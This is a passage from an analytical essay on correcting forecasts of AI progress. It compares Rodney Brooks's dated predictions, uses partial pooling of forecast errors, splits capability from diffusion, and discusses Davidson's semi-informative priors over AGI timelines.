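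The heads of AI companies have also made forecasts that were too early, but by much less than the car executives did, at least when forecasting a few months ahead. A speaker's own record is therefore a better basis for correcting a forecast than the speaker's financial interest. A survey of AI researchers needs a different correction, because its respondents aren't announcing products.

### A sceptic's scorecard

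On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many give only a "no earlier than" year for an event. These predictions are correct even if the event happens decades later or never, so Brooks also notes where progress has been much slower than he expected.

| Prediction in 2018 | Brooks's date | What happened | Brooks's error |
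|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | 2032 or later | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024, with remote help | Expected it at least 8 years too late |
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023–2027 | Large language models in 2023 | None, by Brooks's scoring |
| Two US companies launch people into orbit | By 2022 | The second did so in June 2024 | Expected it too soon |
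| Cargo lands on Mars for later human use | 2026 or later | Nobody had sent any by January 2026 | Expected it too soon |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | 2027 or later | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Expected it too soon |
| Laboratory robot carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 or later | No plausible demonstration by mid-2026 | Expected it too soon |

Many readers in 2018 thought Brooks very pessimistic, but he now judges that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. For example, he distrusted SpaceX's promise to land cargo on Mars by 2022 and added four years to it. That doubled the expected wait, but it was still not enough.

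Brooks's taxi forecast erred the other way. Waymo's service arrived after half of the predicted wait or less, a log error of −0.7 or lower. Brooks doesn't consider this a plain miss, because the cars still need remote help. Under his strict definition, the service hasn't arrived, and his date of 2032 could still be right. Under the looser definition, it arrived a few years after the executives promised and eight years before Brooks's date. Any correction based on self-driving cars has to use the same definition for the executives' forecasts and Brooks's.

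Brooks correctly predicted that something big would appear in AI in 2023 at the earliest, and that somebody had already published the key idea. But he had no idea that it would be language models, and he had been expecting something beyond deep learning. Language models are built on deep learning, as he explains in the same review, so a stricter scorer might count his prediction as only partly correct.

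Brooks's other long-standing forecast is that driverless taxis won't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In the summer of 2026 he declared it safe, reasoning that Waymo would end the year in ten cities and couldn't multiply that by five in 2027. By the end of October Waymo was already in 15, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold. Brooks will probably still be right about the date, but he underestimated how many cities Waymo would reach in 2026.

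## Can a forecaster use both records at once?

A forecaster can use both records. In the invented example at the start, correcting a ten-year forecast by a narrow class gave 5.5 years, and correcting it by a broad class gave 12.2. The forecaster could average the two corrections, or split the forecast into parts and correct each part by the class that suits it.

### Partial pooling

Statisticians often have to estimate something for a group with few measurements. A lecture from the University of Toronto uses measurements from counties in Minnesota, where Anoka has 52 and Lac Qui Parle has two. An average of two measurements is unreliable, but the average for all counties doesn't reflect anything specific to Lac Qui Parle. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the county's own average and the overall average. A county with many measurements gets an estimate close to its own average,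 and a county with none gets the overall average.

In forecasting, AI resembles Lac Qui Parle, because few independent events lie behind its record. The weight on the deep-learning record is

*V* ÷ (*V* + *s*²/*n*),

and the rest goes to the longer technology record. *V* is the variance of the average log error between technologies, so it is large if forecasters are usually early on some technologies and late on others. *s*² is the variance of single errors within one technology, and *n* is the number of independent surprises.

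Win Vector's *Partial Pooling* derives this weight from two sources of error. If the forecaster puts weight *w* on AI's own record, chance variation in that record contributes *w*² × *s*²/*n* to the expected squared error. The difference between AI and the average technology contributes (1 − *w*)² × *V*. The formula gives the *w* that minimizes the sum. The weight rises with the number of surprises and falls towards zero if technologies hardly differ.

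In a simulation with ten groups of three observations each, Win Vector found that pooling cut the average squared error for one group from 31.7 to 15.0. Win Vector deliberately made the groups similar, which favours pooling.

The table applies the formula to the earlier log errors, −0.6 for the narrow class and +0.2 for the broad one. All the numbers are illustrative. Here *s* is 0.8, so a single event typically differs from its technology's average by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. A *V* of 0.36 means technologies typically differ from the overall average by a factor of 1.8, and a *V* of 0.09 means a factor of 1.35.

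| *V* | *n* | Weight on the narrow record | Pooled log error | Corrected wait for a 10-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 3 | 63% | −0.30 | 7.4 years |
| 0.36 | 1 | 36% | −0.09 | 9.2 years |
| 0.09 | 3 | 30% | −0.04 | 9.6 years |
| 0.09 | 1 | 12% | +0.10 | 11.1 years |

With these log errors, the forecast moves earlier whenever the narrow record gets more than 25% of the weight. That takes one surprise if technologies differ a lot and three if they differ little. Someone who mistook 30 related benchmark results for 30 independent surprises would get 6.4 years even with the smaller *V*, instead of 9.6 or 11.1.

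### How large are *V* and *n*?

The evidence suggests that *n* is small. The deep-learning record contains roughly three big surprises, and they may share causes, so values between one and three are reasonable. Nobody has measured how correlated the surprises are, which would help narrow that range.

There is even less evidence on *V*. Statisticians usually estimate the variance between groups from the data, as *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (2026) describes. To do that here, we would need the average timing error for each of many technologies, but the studies of old forecasts mostly give success rates. In Wise's study, the success rates of the best and worst fields differed by more than chance alone would usually produce, so some fields are probably harder to forecast than others. But success rates don't show how early or late events came,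 so we can't calculate *V* from them.

Forecasters overestimated the cost of solar power and underestimated the cost of nuclear power, which suggests that the direction of the error can also differ between technologies. But these errors are about cost, and people remember the two cases because they are extreme.

A forecaster can't infer *V* from the difference between the two class averages either. In the example, they are 0.8 apart. Under the four combinations in the table, the typical gap between AI's measured average and the overall average would be between 0.55 and 1.0, so a gap of 0.8 would be unremarkable in all four cases.

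The formula also treats the broad average as known. Win Vector warns that choosing this number is "essentially the entire estimation problem started over again". For technology forecasts, it may be the least certain number of all. Mullins's dated events came early about as often as late, which suggests an average near zero, but the forecasts whose events never happened suggest a higher one. All four combinations move the forecast earlier if the broad log error is 0 instead of +0.2, but only the first does if it is +0.4. The forecaster still has to allow separately for events that never happen.

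There is also a case against pooling at all, because *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that it can improve estimates on average while making them worse for a group far from the centre. Replacing a group's own average with the overall one helps only if the squared distance between the group's true average and the overall one is less than *s*²/*n*. With three surprises, that limit is 0.21, or a distance of about 0.46. If AI's true average error were −0.6, it would be 0.8 from the broad average, so replacing AI's own average with the broad one would be a mistake.

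People who call AI unlike any earlier technology are making this kind of claim. They may be right, but the forecaster doesn't know AI's true average and is trying to estimate it. The more someone relies on AI being exceptional, the more they need evidence other than the misses, such as the continued growth in training computation.

### Correcting capability and diffusion separately

Partial pooling applies one factor to the whole forecast. That makes little sense if the forecast depends on both an AI system's ability to do a task and people's decision to use it. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be widely used for some task in ten years, with four years until a system can do the task well enough and six more for it to spread.

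| | Original forecast | Log error used | Corrected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4 years | −0.6 | 2.2 years |
| Diffusion | 6 years | +0.2 | 7.3 years |
| Total | 10 years | | 9.5 years |

The capability arrives in little more than half the expected time, but the date of wide use barely changes. With these factors, that date moves earlier only if the forecaster had expected capability to take more than about 3.3 of the ten years. If the forecaster had expected two years for capability and eight for diffusion, the corrected total would be 10.9 years.

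Applying the longer record's correction to diffusion is an assumption. Much of that record concerns whether and when inventions would appear, not how quickly people would adopt them, and early evidence suggests that AI is spreading faster than most forecasters expected. Leaving the diffusion estimate at six years would give a total of 8.2 years. The slow spread of some earlier technologies is a reason to estimate more than six years for diffusion, but it doesn't show that the correction factor should be 1.22.

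Adding the two numbers is also a simplification, because each stands for a range of possible waits. If both waits have a typical log error of 0.8 and are independent, the median total is about 10.5 years, not 9.5. The median is higher because long delays in either part can add many years, while a wait can't be shorter than zero. By the same calculation, the original four plus six years has a median of over 11, so the correction still moves the forecast earlier.

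The two waits are probably not independent. An investment boom could speed up both research and adoption, and a crash could slow both. If the waits rose and fell together perfectly, adding their medians would give the exact median of the total wait. A reader made a similar objection to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, which multiplies the probabilities of separate steps. The reader thought cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip and power production were likely to come together, in which case multiplying makes the joint probability too low. The stages can also overlap, since companies often start using a system before it does the whole task well, and that would shorten the total wait.

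Splitting a forecast into capability and diffusion works best when someone can check each part separately. A forecaster who names a test for the capability and a level of use for the diffusion will learn which correction was wrong. If the forecaster records only the total, an early capability and a slow rollout can cancel out, and the forecast will look accurate even though both corrections were wrong.

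### Davidson's four reference classes

Open Philanthropy's model of failed research years, discussed earlier under start dates, draws on several reference classes. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson asks what someone in 2021 should have believed about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive if they knew only the inputs to AI research since 1956 and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

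The most important input is the chance of success in the first year of research. Davidson used four reference classes to narrow it down.

| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested first-year chance | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1 in 3,000; perhaps 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic view | Most informative |
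| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, with less than half a success expected per decade | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history, by assumption | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians resolved about 1 in 170 each year | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

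The conjectures have the best data, but solving one is not much like building AGI. The class Davidson considers most relevant is drawn from a list of successes, so he lowered his cautious estimate to allow for the failures it omits. Reichenbach's rule does not resolve this conflict between relevance and reliable statistics. Davidson found no formula useful for combining the four classes, and used his judgement to choose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and a central figure of about 1 in 300. He thinks others could reasonably differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more.

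A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if each calendar year counts as one attempt. Davidson also tried counting attempts by growth in the total work of AI researchers or in the computation used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so each year contained more attempts than the one before. The chance by 2036 rose to 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computation, although the last figure also allows for a later start date. The model therefore combines both records, with the first-year chance based on older technologies and the growth in attempts based on recent AI.

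His final estimate gives 30% of the initial weight to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible, weights he set by intuition. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1–18% by 2036 and 5–35% by 2100.

The model then adjusts those weights according to how well each version predicted that there would be no AGI by the end of 2020. A more optimistic starting point can therefore lead to a more pessimistic forecast, because the years of failure count more heavily against it. In a discussion of Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson considered someone who starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and an 80% belief in Laplace's rule, which gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. After decades of failure, that person should be over 90% sure that AGI is impossible and give it less than a 2% chance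 by 2036. If the first-year chance is 1 in 100 instead, the chance by 2036 is 6.3%.

The model gives a base rate for an event and doesn't correct anyone's forecast for past error. It also leaves out how good current AI systems are and how quickly they are improving, so a forecaster can't treat its 8% as a complete estimate. Davidson says this too, and describes the result as a starting point for considering further evidence.

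Critics questioned both the model and its inputs. Robin Hanson, in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), complained that readers of papers like this must dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the model, saw no sense in a clear-cut "first trial", let alone in using its probability to predict all later ones. A reply pointed out that the assumption of identical trials makes little difference, and that the results depend mostly on the first-year chance and the reference classes used to set it. This answers part of the complaint, but makes the choice of classes more important.

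A reader of Open Philanthropy's summary suspected that the model counts 65 years of failure to produce AGI twice, since that failure may be the only reason we call AGI "highly ambitious." Davidson answered that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all work. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, which would make it too low.

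Reviewers also proposed other reference classes, including hard business problems and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon. Of those three ambitions, only flying to the Moon has happened. A forecaster who gave the class of ancient ambitions much weight would start from much lower odds than one who relied on the 11 successful technologies.

### Fixing the weights in advance

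A forecaster who can choose the weights freely can get any answer between the ones the classes give, and choosing the classes freely widens the range further. In the worked example, pooling the whole ten-year forecast with a *V* of 0.36 and three surprises gives 7.4 years, splitting it into capability and diffusion gives 9.5, and splitting it but using the pooled factor for the capability part gives 10.3. All three procedures are defensible, so a forecaster who picks one after seeing the results can move the date in either direction.

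Real forecasts also leave room to choose how much weight each source gets. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* examined Karnofsky's estimate of when AI would transform the world, which he based on several reports. The three sources with usable numbers put the probability of this happening by 2036 at 25% (a survey of AI experts), 18% (Bio Anchors) and 8% (Davidson). Karnofsky put it at more than 10%. The critics found his forecast reasonable but asked him to state the weight he gave each source.

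The weights matter more for later dates. By 2100 the same sources gave 69%, 80% and 18%, an average of 56%, while Karnofsky gave about two-thirds. If he had used only these three, he would have had to give Davidson's report less than a third of the weight. He had other evidence too, so readers can't work out the weight he actually gave it. Open Philanthropy's reports also differed widely. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that Davidson's report had a much longer median than Bio Anchors, and a later report on computation and AI takeoff a much shorter one.

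Davidson acknowledges that he sometimes used his view of a reasonable final probability to limit the inputs, and adjusted the two until they were consistent. This can be sensible, because an absurd result is evidence of a bad input. For example, his class of technologies under development in 2020 rules out odds that would predict implausibly many transformative inventions. But the resulting forecast isn't independent support for the view that helped to shape it.

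The remedy is to fix the choices before calculating the corrected date. A forecaster should write down:

- which past forecasts belong to each class
- how to score events that haven't happened
- which results count as one surprise
- the values of *V* and *s*, or the weights themselves
- whether to split the forecast, and where

Someone else should be able to apply these choices to a new forecast and get the same date. If the forecaster has no good reason to prefer one value of *V*, they can publish the answers for several, as in the table above, instead of the one they like best. Davidson's interactive tool similarly lets readers enter their own inputs and see how far the result moves.

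A forecaster who fixes the weights in advance can still respond to evidence by also fixing the rule for changing them. Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in two descriptions of AI forecasts, one with an average log error of −0.6 and the other with +0.2, and *s* is again 0.8. If the next independent milestone arrives in half the forecast time, the weight on the first description rises from 50% to 65%. If it takes twice the forecast time, the weight falls from 50% to 25%. The forecaster has to wait for the late milestones in a batch before updating on it, so that early arrivals don't dominate.

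Writing down the weights first can't make the choice between these two records blind, because anyone choosing weights today already knows which record moves a forecast earlier and which moves it later. But it does stop the forecaster from changing the weights for each new question. The fairest test would use forecasts that nobody can score yet, such as those on the tournament questions that resolve in 2030, with the reference classes and weights published beforehand.
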